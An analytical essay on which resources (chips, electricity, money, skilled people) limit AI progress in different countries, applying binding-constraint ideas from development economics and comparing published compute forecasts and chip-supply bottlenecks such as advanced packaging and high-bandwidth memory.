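# Which resource limits AI progress in which country, and what that does to forecasts

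## What does it mean for a resource to limit AI progress, and how can one tell?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) need chips, electricity, money and skilled people in large amounts. Countries hold these resources in different proportions. One may have money and spare power but few chips, while another has chips and researchers but no grid connection for its next data centre. Anyone who forecasts AI progress makes assumptions about these shortages, often without stating them. A single-constraint forecast assumes one limit for the whole world. A country-by-country forecast gives each country its own limit, independent of the others. A linked forecast also gives countries different limits, but these affect one another through trade, investment and export rules. Choosing among the three requires a precise definition of a limit and a way to recognise one.

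### From money to models

A company that wants better models first raises money and spends it on long-lived assets (capital expenditure), such as chips, the buildings that house and cool them, and sometimes power plants. Chips provide computing power when they have electricity and fast connections to one another. The company uses that computing power for experiments, for training (fitting a model to data) and for running finished models for customers, whose payments help finance the next round of spending. The total number of chips and its growth are key to all these uses, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

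The resources in this chain grow at different rates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost doubled every twelve and their power requirement every thirteen. Computing power per watt therefore rose by about a third a year, and computing power per dollar by about a quarter. A country that is short of electricity now may no longer be short of it in a few years, even if it adds no generating capacity.

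An AI chip is assembled from several parts, and a shortage of any one of them can cause a shortage of chips. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Beside it are stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it working. Both usually sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. Advanced packaging joins these parts into one chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, calls its main version CoWoS. Manufacturers cannot make a single logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers put several in one package. The Blackwell chip from the American designer Nvidia, for instance, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM, according to a 2026 Epoch AI report on the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Different chip models also draw on the same supply of parts and packaging.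 The think tank IFP warns that, when supply is tight, making older Nvidia chips for China would take memory, logic and packaging capacity away from newer ones.

Because chips differ so much in computing power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of about one to four. In H100e, the figures are 880,000 and 23 million, or about one to 26.

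H100e measures a chip's peak speed, which the chip reaches only when data always arrives in time, and data is often late. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* notes that arithmetic is only part of what determines a chip's performance. The unit leaves out memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software. Two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 have the same logic dies, and so count as the same number of H100e, but one moves 1.6 terabytes a second to and from memory and the other moves 4. The version with faster memory is much better for generating text, because the chip must read the model repeatedly.

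It can also be unclear whose chips to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the computing power a developer uses from what it owns, since developers can rent. For a country, one could instead count the chips on its territory, regardless of who owns or uses them, and the three totals may differ widely.

### Two formulas

Suppose that every chip needs a fixed amount of electricity and a fixed amount of money. The computing power available to a country is then

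*usable compute = min(chips, power / power per chip, budget / cost per chip)*

where "min" picks the smallest term. Each term gives the number of chips that one resource could support. The resource with the smallest term is the binding constraint: one more unit of it raises output, while more of the others does not. The gain from one more unit is the resource's shadow price, and it is zero for a resource that does not bind. Both ideas belong to linear programming, the mathematics of getting the most out of limited inputs. In USMA's *Lesson 52* (2025), course notes from the US Military Academy, a constraint is binding when the best available plan uses it up completely.

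Suppose Country A owns 1 million H100e and has 1 gigawatt (GW) of power for them. If each unit draws 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including cooling and other equipment, the country can run about 714,000 of them and the other 286,000 sit idle, so power is the limit. One more megawatt would run another 714 units, while 1,000 more units would also sit idle. Now suppose Country B has 2 GW but only 300,000 H100e, which draw 0.42 GW. Chips are the limit there, and still would be if each unit drew twice as much power, because the total would be only 0.84 GW.

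About 1,014,000 H100e run across the two countries. Together they have 1.3 million H100e and enough power for 2.1 million, so a forecast based on the pooled totals would count every chip as running. That figure is 28 per cent too high, and it wrongly implies that chips are the limit in Country A, which is short of power. If A can sell its idle chips to B or rent them out there, the pooled forecast becomes correct, because B has ample power for them. Whether A can do so depends on trade and policy, so one rule change can make the pooled forecast the right one to use.

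The result for Country A also depends on the assumed 1.4 kW per unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100e, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that this hardware needs over 10 GW. That is roughly 0.7 kW per unit, half the assumed figure, probably because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt and perhaps because the estimate covers less of the surrounding equipment. At 0.7 kW, Country A could power 1.4 million units, which is more than it owns, so chips would be the limit instead of power. The limit changes from power to chips at 1 kW per unit. No plausible correction would change the result for Country B, where the threshold is 6.7 kW.

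Fixed proportions are a strong assumption. Economists relax it with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For two inputs, X₁ and X₂, it reads

*Y = [a·X₁^ρ + (1 − a)·X₂^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)*

Y is output, *a* is the weight of the first input, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches zero, ρ goes to minus infinity and the smaller input dominates the sum, so Y approaches min(X₁, X₂). The scarcest-input formula is therefore the limiting case in which neither input can replace the other. The table shows output when one input grows from 1 and the other stays at 1, with equal weights.

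| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output after one input doubles | Output after it grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 |

If one input doubles while the other stays fixed, output is similar whether σ is 0.5 or 2. If that input grows a hundredfold, output is fifteen times higher when σ is 2 than when it is 0.5. Two forecasters who disagree about σ may therefore make similar forecasts for next year and very different ones for the next decade. When σ is below 1, output also has a ceiling. At 0.5, increasing one input alone can't more than double output.

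In this version the shadow price of the first input is a·(Y/X₁)^(1/σ), which is never quite zero. Binding is therefore a matter of degree, and the "binding" input is the one that adds most to output for a given percentage increase.

How well one input can replace another depends on the pair. A running data centre needs chips and electricity in almost fixed proportions, although operators can slow their chips down and spread the same power over more of them. A larger number of chips can partly make up for lower quality. Huawei links 384 of its weaker chips into one tightly connected system, whereas Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. Researchers can replace computing power to a limited extent by finding algorithms that reach the same result with less of it, but they need computing power to test their ideas. Substitution also becomes easier over time, so using a single value of σ for all horizons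 is a simplification. Almost no input can replace another within a month, but within five years designers can fit a chip to the memory they can get, and builders can move to where the electricity is.

### Tests from development economics

The formulas require quantities that are often unknown for AI, because companies keep much of this information secret. The binding constraint then has to be inferred from indirect signs. Development economists have long worked on a similar problem, since poor countries lack nearly everything but not every shortage holds back growth. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued that governments had followed long lists of reforms with meagre results because many of the reforms did not address a binding constraint. In their model, each distortion in the economy has a multiplier, which is its shadow price, and they advise governments to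 target the distortion with the largest multiplier.

Their comparison of Brazil and El Salvador shows that a resource can be scarce without limiting growth. Both countries saved little and had poorly educated workforces. But borrowing was expensive in Brazil, where the real overnight interest rate exceeded 30 per cent in the late 1990s, and the country had borrowed almost as much as it could from abroad. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, and investment did not rise when its emigrants sent home much more money. Returns to education were among the highest in the region in Brazil and below average in El Salvador. Low savings therefore limited growth only in Brazil, because El Salvador lacked things worth investing in.

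*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) turned this reasoning into a general method. It yields four tests, which the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, sets out in its *Constraints Analysis*. If a resource limits growth, its price should be high; changes in its supply should change investment or growth; firms should go to some expense to get around the shortage; and those that need little of the resource should do better than those that need a lot. The agency illustrates the last test with a desert, where camels live but hippos, which need much more water, do not. Applied to AI, the tests would give the following results.

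| Test | Chips | Power | Money | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High price | Rental rates stay high and old chips hold their value | Builders pay a premium for sites that already have a grid connection | Developers borrow at high rates or give up large stakes | Pay for AI researchers outruns pay for other engineers |
| Relief raises output | New deliveries go to work at once | A new connection starts up idle chips | A funding round soon becomes running hardware | New hires improve models on the same hardware |
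| Work-arounds | Smuggling, stockpiling, renting abroad | Private gas turbines, remote sites | Leasing, credit from suppliers | Foreign offices, buying start-ups for their staff |
| Light users thrive | Small models flourish, large training runs are absent | Small sites open while large campuses stall | Firms that build on free models outnumber those that train their own | Firms that buy finished models do well, research labs do not |

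None of these signs is conclusive. Price is the most direct, but McCulloch and Zileviciute (2017), in *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?*, point out that although a binding constraint must have a high shadow price, a high shadow price doesn't prove that a resource is the binding constraint, since another may matter even more. They also warn that the shadow price can differ from what customers pay. Most governments regulate electricity tariffs, and a utility that must sell below cost cannot afford to expand, so power may be both cheap and severely short. Chip prices can mislead too, because a seller that keeps to its list price during a shortage will have longer delivery times instead of higher prices, and one with few rivals can charge a lot without any shortage.

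The Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Guidelines for Conducting a Constraints Analysis* (2009) suggest checking interest rates and wages against other evidence when judging whether money or skilled people are scarce. Low interest rates do not rule out a shortage of money if lending is also low, because banks may be refusing some borrowers. High rates may reflect a risky country, inefficient banks or a real lack of savings, and these need different remedies. A wage premium for skilled workers is stronger evidence of a shortage when few of them are unemployed. If recent graduates with higher degrees cannot find jobs, their training probably does not match what employers want. By this standard, the enormous pay of a few famous AI researchers is weak evidence about the supply of researchers in general.

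Relieving a shortage gives better evidence when only one resource changes, as with El Salvador's money from abroad. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, recommends looking for such outside shocks and comparing how prices and quantities respond. An export rule that suddenly cuts off chips but leaves power stations and staff unchanged comes close to this. An ordinary funding round does not, because the company spends the money on chips, power contracts and staff at the same time. Growth can also strain a resource without being limited by it. McCulloch and Zileviciute note that economic growth raises demand for electricity, and that Ethiopia and Tanzania grew fast with very poor supply. A strained grid around a cluster of data centres may likewise result from AI's growth there without yet limiting it.

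Some work-arounds are hard to explain without a shortage, and Huawei's response to limited HBM is one of them. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, about half use slower memory instead of HBM and another third or so depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM, which leaves 240,000 with HBM from Chinese factories. Other work-arounds have more ordinary explanations. African firms would keep many of their generators even with a perfectly reliable grid, according to a study that McCulloch and Zileviciute cite, and a cloud company may design its own chip just to avoid paying Nvidia's margin. A successful work-around also lowers the shadow price of the resource it replaces, so a country with many private gas turbines may have had a power constraint that the turbines have largely removed.

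The comparison of light and heavy users is probably the weakest test for AI. Even in development economics, the evidence for it is thin. McCulloch and Zileviciute found suggestive cases, such as the near absence of power-intensive industries in Uganda, but no study that established the cause. The test is harder to apply to AI because training a large model takes large amounts of chips, power, money and research talent. A country with many application start-ups and no large developer could be short of any of these.

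Asking companies what limits them can give a misleading answer. In World Bank surveys of firms in sub-Saharan Africa, about 26 per cent named access to finance as their biggest obstacle, against 14 per cent for electricity. Yet only 12 of the 55 diagnostic studies that McCulloch and Zileviciute reviewed found that costly finance was a binding constraint, while over 40 per cent found that electricity was. Part of the reason may be that firms complain about finance for bad projects as well as good ones. Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, write from long practice that a finance constraint is often harder to disprove than to prove. Surveys also miss firms that never opened because of a shortage. Public claims by AI executives that chips or power are holding them back deserve at least as much caution, since the executives may want subsidies or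 permits.

All the tests presuppose strong demand. As the Millennium Challenge Corporation stresses, a resource can be a binding constraint only where supply is low and demand is high, and a country with few AI chips may just have few customers for them. Lippolis (2022) reviews the field in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* and reports that some critics think the method fails when supply and demand are both lacking. Others ask why a country must remove one constraint completely when it could halve two. Lippolis also judges the method more useful for starting growth in a stagnant economy than for steering one that already grows fast, where the constraints that appear later matter more, and he doubts that any method can predict those. This criticism bears most on AI because few industries grow faster.

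### Limits on use today and on growth over five years

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco had already found this difficulty in the Dominican Republic. Modest reforms there brought more than a decade of rapid growth, until a banking crisis ended it in 2002. In their reading, weak institutions had not mattered much at first, but growth made them a tighter constraint.

The same can happen with any input to AI. Existing stocks determine what limits use today, but growth over five years is limited by how fast each stock can expand. That depends on lead time, the interval between deciding to add a resource and being able to use it. Suppose power is the limit in Country A now. If A can finish new plants within three years, its limit in year five may well be chips or money. Epoch AI expects Huawei's main weakness to begin shifting from the supply of HBM to the performance of each chip by 2028.

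The scarcest-input formula does not work for growth rates, because the slowest-growing input does not limit progress while there is still plenty of it. Country B has power for 1.43 million H100e and owns 300,000. If its chips grow by 45 per cent a year and its power by 15, power does not become the scarcer of the two for almost seven years. A teaching calculator on a Stanford course site applies the formula to growth rates. By default, chip production grows by 45 per cent a year, network speed by 35, memory bandwidth by 28 and energy by 15, and the calculator returns energy as the bottleneck. Its makers call it a toy and list what it omits, including differences between regions, but ignoring the available quantities is a more basic problem.

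If the power needed per H100e keeps falling as the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* imply, 15 per cent more electricity a year supports about 53 per cent more H100e a year, and power never becomes the limit in Country B. This somewhat overstates the savings, because existing chips would still draw as much power as before. The result also depends on how fast the chip stock grows. If Country B's stock doubled every year, power would become the limit after just under six years. Country A, with the original 45 per cent growth in chips and the same falling power needs, would remain short of electricity for a little over six years.

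## How do existing AI forecasts represent these limits?

A forecaster has to decide which resources to count, how fast each can grow and whose supply matters. Most AI forecasters work out the first two in detail and spend little time on the third. They usually estimate either the largest model any company could train or the world's total stock of chips, so countries appear only where the data happen to be national.

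### Four ceilings on one training run

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether the computing power used to train the largest models could keep growing fourfold a year. Training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The largest training runs of 2024 took about 5 × 10²⁵, and six more years of growth at that rate would raise this to 2 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of four factors would allow in 2030.

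| Ceiling | What one developer could use in 2030 | Largest training run (operations) | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | United States |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | World |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (words or pieces of words) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | World |
| Latency | Runs of up to about nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | The same everywhere |

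Latency is the unavoidable delay in passing data through a model and between chips. Training takes many steps in sequence, and extra chips cannot make a step shorter than this delay, so latency limits the number of steps in a run of a given length.

Epoch AI started its power estimate from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with 27 MW of capacity. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long, so the power needed would rise only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 GW. It also projected that American data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW, and that other uses would take 60 GW of that. One company could devote about 26 per cent of the remaining 30 GW, or 8 GW, to a single run.

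The lowest ceiling determines the result, as in the scarcest-input formula. Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first limit on anything larger, followed by chips. The growth trend leads to the same figure, so neither resource would slow growth before 2030. Epoch AI did not include money among the ceilings and left open whether anyone would pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of hardware that such a run would need.

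This comparison combines American power with the world's chip supply, which makes sense for an American company that can buy chips from anywhere but builds only at home. If the company could also build abroad and found enough power there, chips would limit its training run to about 9 × 10²⁹ operations in Epoch AI's median case. That is 4.5 times the power-limited run, or a little more than one extra year of growth at fourfold a year. Neither figure would be right for a Chinese company, which uses a different grid and cannot buy freely from the world's chip supply. Epoch AI did assume that American power and chip production would tend to grow together (a rank correlation of 0.5), because investors who buy more chips will probably pay for more electricity too.

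The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, continues this approach. At current growth rates, the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. The report expects American construction to support runs on the scale of 10 GW and concludes that energy will probably not limit computing power this decade, though 10 GW would not be enough for runs at the top of that range. It estimates that chip supply could allow a run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, while the trend requires only 10,000 times. The report's main uncertainty is whether investment will continue at this level.

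These power figures also depend on the American share of the world's AI capacity, which Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* assumes will stay at 50 per cent. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), which counts identifiable AI data centres, puts that share at 67 per cent in 2024. For the same world total, that would mean a third more demand on American grids. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, extended the analysis to investment and to running finished models, and again found that growth could continue to 2030. Its main reasons for doubt were a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

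### Delays instead of ceilings

A ceiling for 2030 shows how much could exist by then, but not whether companies will order it in time. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that growth would slow well before it reached any physical limit, because larger projects take longer. A company can rent a few hundred chips within days. Much larger amounts require new buildings, then new power plants, and eventually new chip factories.

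| Investment in computing power | Main step | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 0.5 |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 |

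Lead time rises by about a year for each tenfold increase in computing power. In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power, growing about 2.2 times a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Epoch AI expected it around 2035 because lead times would lengthen.

The five-year delay depends on the assumption that investors wait for the results of one expansion before they pay for the next, so the delays add up. A simple reconstruction gives about the same answer. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps, but a little over five yearly steps at 2.2 times a year. Each yearly step has a lead time about four months longer than the one before, and delays of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months total five years. If companies order the next expansion before the last one has opened, the delays overlap and the combined delay could be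 less than two years.

Epoch AI raised this doubt itself. Better benchmarks might let investors judge returns without waiting for a product. Builders can also work faster than usual. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although one to two years is more typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay for a crash programme. Epoch AI also gives the size of the effect as about a year per tenfold increase in one part of the essay and eight months in another, and says it might be only four months. Four months would put the trillion-dollar cluster at around 2032 by the same calculation. Epoch AI was still confident that lead times would lengthen and slow growth.

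Spending has not slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI also expects its capacity to rise from 1.9 GW in 2025 to the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. This is a mild slowdown at most, although the argument implies that delays will be small at first and much larger later.

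Most of the evidence for the longer lead times comes from the US, including power plant construction times, federal environmental reviews and TSMC's factory in Arizona. Lead times would be very different in a country that connects power plants faster but cannot import chipmaking equipment.

### A world total with a share for China

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated the world's stock of AI chips year by year and divided it among companies and countries. It supports *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. Dean expected the stock to grow 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Better chips would contribute a factor of 1.35 a year and larger production a factor of 1.65. The production estimate depends on the supply of advanced packaging and HBM. Dean thought both could double each year, but used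 a lower figure because newer designs are harder to make. He expected silicon wafers to become a limit only after 2027, slowing production growth to about 1.25 times a year.

China's share of the world's AI computing power stays nearly constant in this forecast. Its four largest technology companies own 9 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2027. Dean also counts about half of the chips outside the United States and China, many of them in Malaysia and Singapore, towards China's share, because Chinese companies probably rent them or smuggle them home. China therefore uses about 12 to 14 per cent throughout. How it uses this computing power changes much more, with nine-tenths going to developing the most advanced AI by 2027, largely in one national project.

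The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, argued in *Why America Wins* that this would leave China three to six months behind. It estimated that the United States had 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent, and expected little change through 2027 even if export controls were poorly enforced. But the American chips are divided among several companies. A Chinese national project with 10 per cent of the world total would face a leading American company with 15 to 20 per cent, so the fivefold national advantage would shrink to at most twofold between the leading projects.

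The group treated energy and talent as secondary limits. Demand for energy follows from the number of chips, and the group expected the United States to find enough power through 2028. It estimated that a thousandfold larger pool of excellent researchers would speed up progress only 25-fold, because they would lack computing power for their experiments. It concluded that a Chinese advantage in talent of two to four times would hardly matter. That conclusion is too strong, because if progress rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, the same figures imply that doubling them speeds it up by about 40 per cent and quadrupling them by about 90 per cent. The group also limited its argument to the near term. It thought that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s, and that strict export controls could decide whether the American lead lasted until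 2035 or nearly vanished by 2030.

Dean's chip totals have held up well. Dean forecast 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted more than 15 million in January 2026. Dean also forecast that 25 million would be produced during 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia and Huawei alone come to about 24 million, and Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100e of Google's chips in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, slightly faster than Dean expected. The power figures are harder to check, because estimates for about the start of 2026 range from just over 10 GW to about 30 GW.

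China's share is much less certain than the total. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still considers 12 per cent reasonable, but says the group has no clear idea of the true figure. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to another scenario, uses Epoch AI's data on chip owners and puts the share at about 11 per cent in gigawatts but only 5 per cent in H100e, because Chinese chips do less arithmetic per watt. Dean's forecast was in H100e, so it may be more than double the true share, although it also includes chips that China uses but doesn't own. The AI Futures Project update also finds no sign that China has merged its AI projects. The group had expected the resulting concentration of chips to keep China's lag small, yet even without it the best Chinese models are about four months behind by one measure, close to the original forecast.

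### Compute growth as an input or as a result

Dean's forecast ends in 2027. Modellers who forecast further ahead have to decide whether to set the growth of computing power in advance or let investors in the model choose it.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) takes the first approach. It forecasts when AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research, using projections of the leading developer's computing power and human workforce. The group expects growth in both to slow as companies meet limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. This slower growth puts the forecast for a superhuman coder about one year later than in the group's earlier model. Counting the computing power that researchers need for experiments adds about another year. The two models' forecasts differ by five years in total, mostly because of other changes, such as smaller estimates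 of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated.

All the named limits enter the model through the same input paths, so the model does not separate a shortage of electricity from a shortage of money. It also covers only the leading developer, so a constraint in another country affects the forecast only if it changes that company's path. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also relies on the computing power of one company, OpenAI.

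The AI Futures Project has not changed its projected inputs since December 2025. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would value more than its entire staff of human programmers. The change did not come from a higher forecast of computing power, though Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, now expects more capital expenditure than in December. The dates also do not allow for government action. Since August, the group has stated that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its separate scenario, *AI 2040*, does include policy, with the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

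*GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model from Epoch AI, takes the second approach. Investment pays for computing power, which trains and runs more capable AI, which automates more work and raises output. Higher output and the prospect of further automation then justify more investment. In terms of the scarcest-input formula, a high shadow price for computing power attracts investment that relieves the shortage. Adjustment costs slow this process, because adding capacity quickly costs more than adding it gradually.

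According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the optimal investment in AI for 2025 in GATE's simulations is $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. Epoch AI called this result dubious in its lead-time essay, and noted that GATE does not explicitly include the years needed to build factories and power plants. But it also warned against adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable, since the modeller may then be choosing the answer. The lead times in the table above come from real projects, so including them would be less arbitrary than most such corrections. GATE also describes a single economy in which enough money can relieve any shortage, so it does not represent a Chinese company that is barred from buying Nvidia's best chips at any price.

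### Forecasts with separate regions

Several forecasts from 2026 do separate countries or regions. Europe 2031 gives four regions shares of a world total that grows from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. Annual growth slows from 2.2 times to 1.25 times, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. About 700 of these machines could produce chips for 780 to 870 GW between 2026 and 2031 if they made only AI chips. If they spent half their time on AI chips, they could produce enough for 390 to 430 GW, just above the forecast. Other forecasts focus on a different shortage, such as memory in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026).

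In the first scenario of Europe 2031, the United States has a little under 70 per cent of the total by 2031, China 15, Europe slightly over 5 and the rest of the world about 11. In the second, a more ambitious European policy raises Europe's share to 15 per cent. The United States loses about 9 percentage points, while China loses only about 1.5 because it increasingly relies on its own chips. The world total stays the same, since chipmakers already produce nearly as much as they can. The regions therefore affect each other only by competing for a fixed supply of chips. If some American chips lacked electricity, moving them to Europe could raise the number in use, as in the example of Countries A and B. Europe 2031 acknowledges that European sites might start up faster but does not estimate the effect.

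Forecasts of regional shares differ widely. An earlier draft from Europe 2031 reports that AI Futures Project gives the United States 84 per cent in 2030 and China 16 per cent, leaving nothing for other countries. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, from November 2026, adds up publicly disclosed plans, which total 48.5 GW in 2030, including 35.3 GW in the United States, 2.5 GW in China and 1.4 GW in the United Kingdom. China's share is only 5 per cent, probably because its companies disclose so little. The total is also a poor guide to how much capacity will exist, since Dean expected the world to pass it by the end of 2027.

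Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives policy the largest role. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightens export controls and stops Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models (distillation). In the scenario where it does not, Chinese companies come close to the frontier or overtake it. Anthropic competes with those companies and campaigns for tighter controls, so its scenarios are better evidence of how much could depend on policy than of how likely either outcome is.

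*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) comes closest to a linked forecast. In its model, each country has its own limits on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. Investment raises these limits after different delays, foreign suppliers can raise them further, and a rival can try to lower them. A country's AI growth therefore continues beyond what its own resources allow for as long as the country has access to other countries' resources. The model is a diagram of causes and effects without numbers, so it cannot yet produce dates.

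| Forecast | Limit it assumes | Do countries differ? | Do limits respond to prices and policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, scaling to 2030 | Lowest of power, chips, data and latency | No: American power, world chips | Includes planned expansion, leaves out investment decisions |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Investment, with enough power and chips to 2030 | No: American power, world chips | Leaves future investment open |
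| Epoch AI, lead times | Construction time and cautious investors | No: mostly American examples | Money adds capacity after a delay, which governments could shorten |
| Dean | Packaging and HBM | China has a nearly fixed share | Export controls affect only the assumed share |
| AI Futures Project, AI Futures Model | Preset paths for computing power and labour | No: leading developer only | No |
| *GATE* | Cost of rapid expansion | No: one economy | Strongly to expected returns, not to trade rules |
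| Europe 2031 | EUV lithography | Yes: four regions share one total | Policy changes the shares but not the total |
| *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* | Disclosed construction plans | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | China's access to chips | Yes: United States and China | To policy, through export controls |
| Clancy and Naugle | Chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers | Yes, with links between them | Yes, but without numbers |

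## What limits the world supply of AI chips?

Chip production is the most likely single limit on AI progress worldwide, because few companies control it. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the main chokepoints besides TSMC are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. All the large chip designers except Huawei depend on these suppliers, so a shortage at any one supplier affects all of those designers. Export controls have largely cut Huawei off from TSMC, and it relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

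### Packaging and memory in 2025

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) had used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI chips in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. It concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

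Epoch AI starts its estimate from chip sales, which it infers mainly from company revenue and average prices. For Nvidia and AMD, it adds chips and parts in inventory, because these use up supply before any sale. It then calculates how much of each part the chips require. The size of a die and the share of dies that work determine the number of logic wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut dies). Each chip's memory and package size determine its use of HBM and CoWoS.

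To estimate the supply of logic wafers, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from its 3- to 5-nanometre processes by the price of a wafer, then scaled the result up because TSMC has only about 90 per cent of the market. This gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For packaging, it used analysts' estimates that TSMC's capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, or about 600,000 wafers over the period. It used Micron's figures to estimate the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market at $31.6 billion. The three totals cover slightly different periods, because manufacturers make a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before.

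Because many of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It gave each uncertain input a range and a most likely value, drew random values for all of them many times, and reported the median share with a 90 per cent interval. The draws are independent, so the intervals may be too narrow if several estimates are wrong in the same direction. This doesn't matter much because the gap between the shares is so large. If Epoch AI had overestimated chip sales, all three shares would be too high by a similar proportion. AI chips would have to use more than seven times as many logic dies as Epoch AI estimated to take as large a share of the logic supply as they do of packaging.

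To make twice as many AI chips in 2025, the four companies would have needed about 24 per cent of advanced logic wafers and over 180 per cent of the world's packaging capacity. They might have got the wafers by outbidding makers of phones and laptops, but they could not have bought enough packaging at any price.

The evidence that packaging limits the supply of AI chips is stronger than the evidence that memory does. Epoch AI compared the use of packaging with estimated capacity, so a share above 90 per cent means that the factories were nearly full. For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it compared use with the value of the market, which is roughly what buyers spent. AI chips are the main product that uses HBM, so their designers would account for most of that spending even without a shortage. The better evidence for a memory shortage comes from the memory makers. In December 2025 a Micron executive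 called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry.

### Shortages of all three parts in 2026

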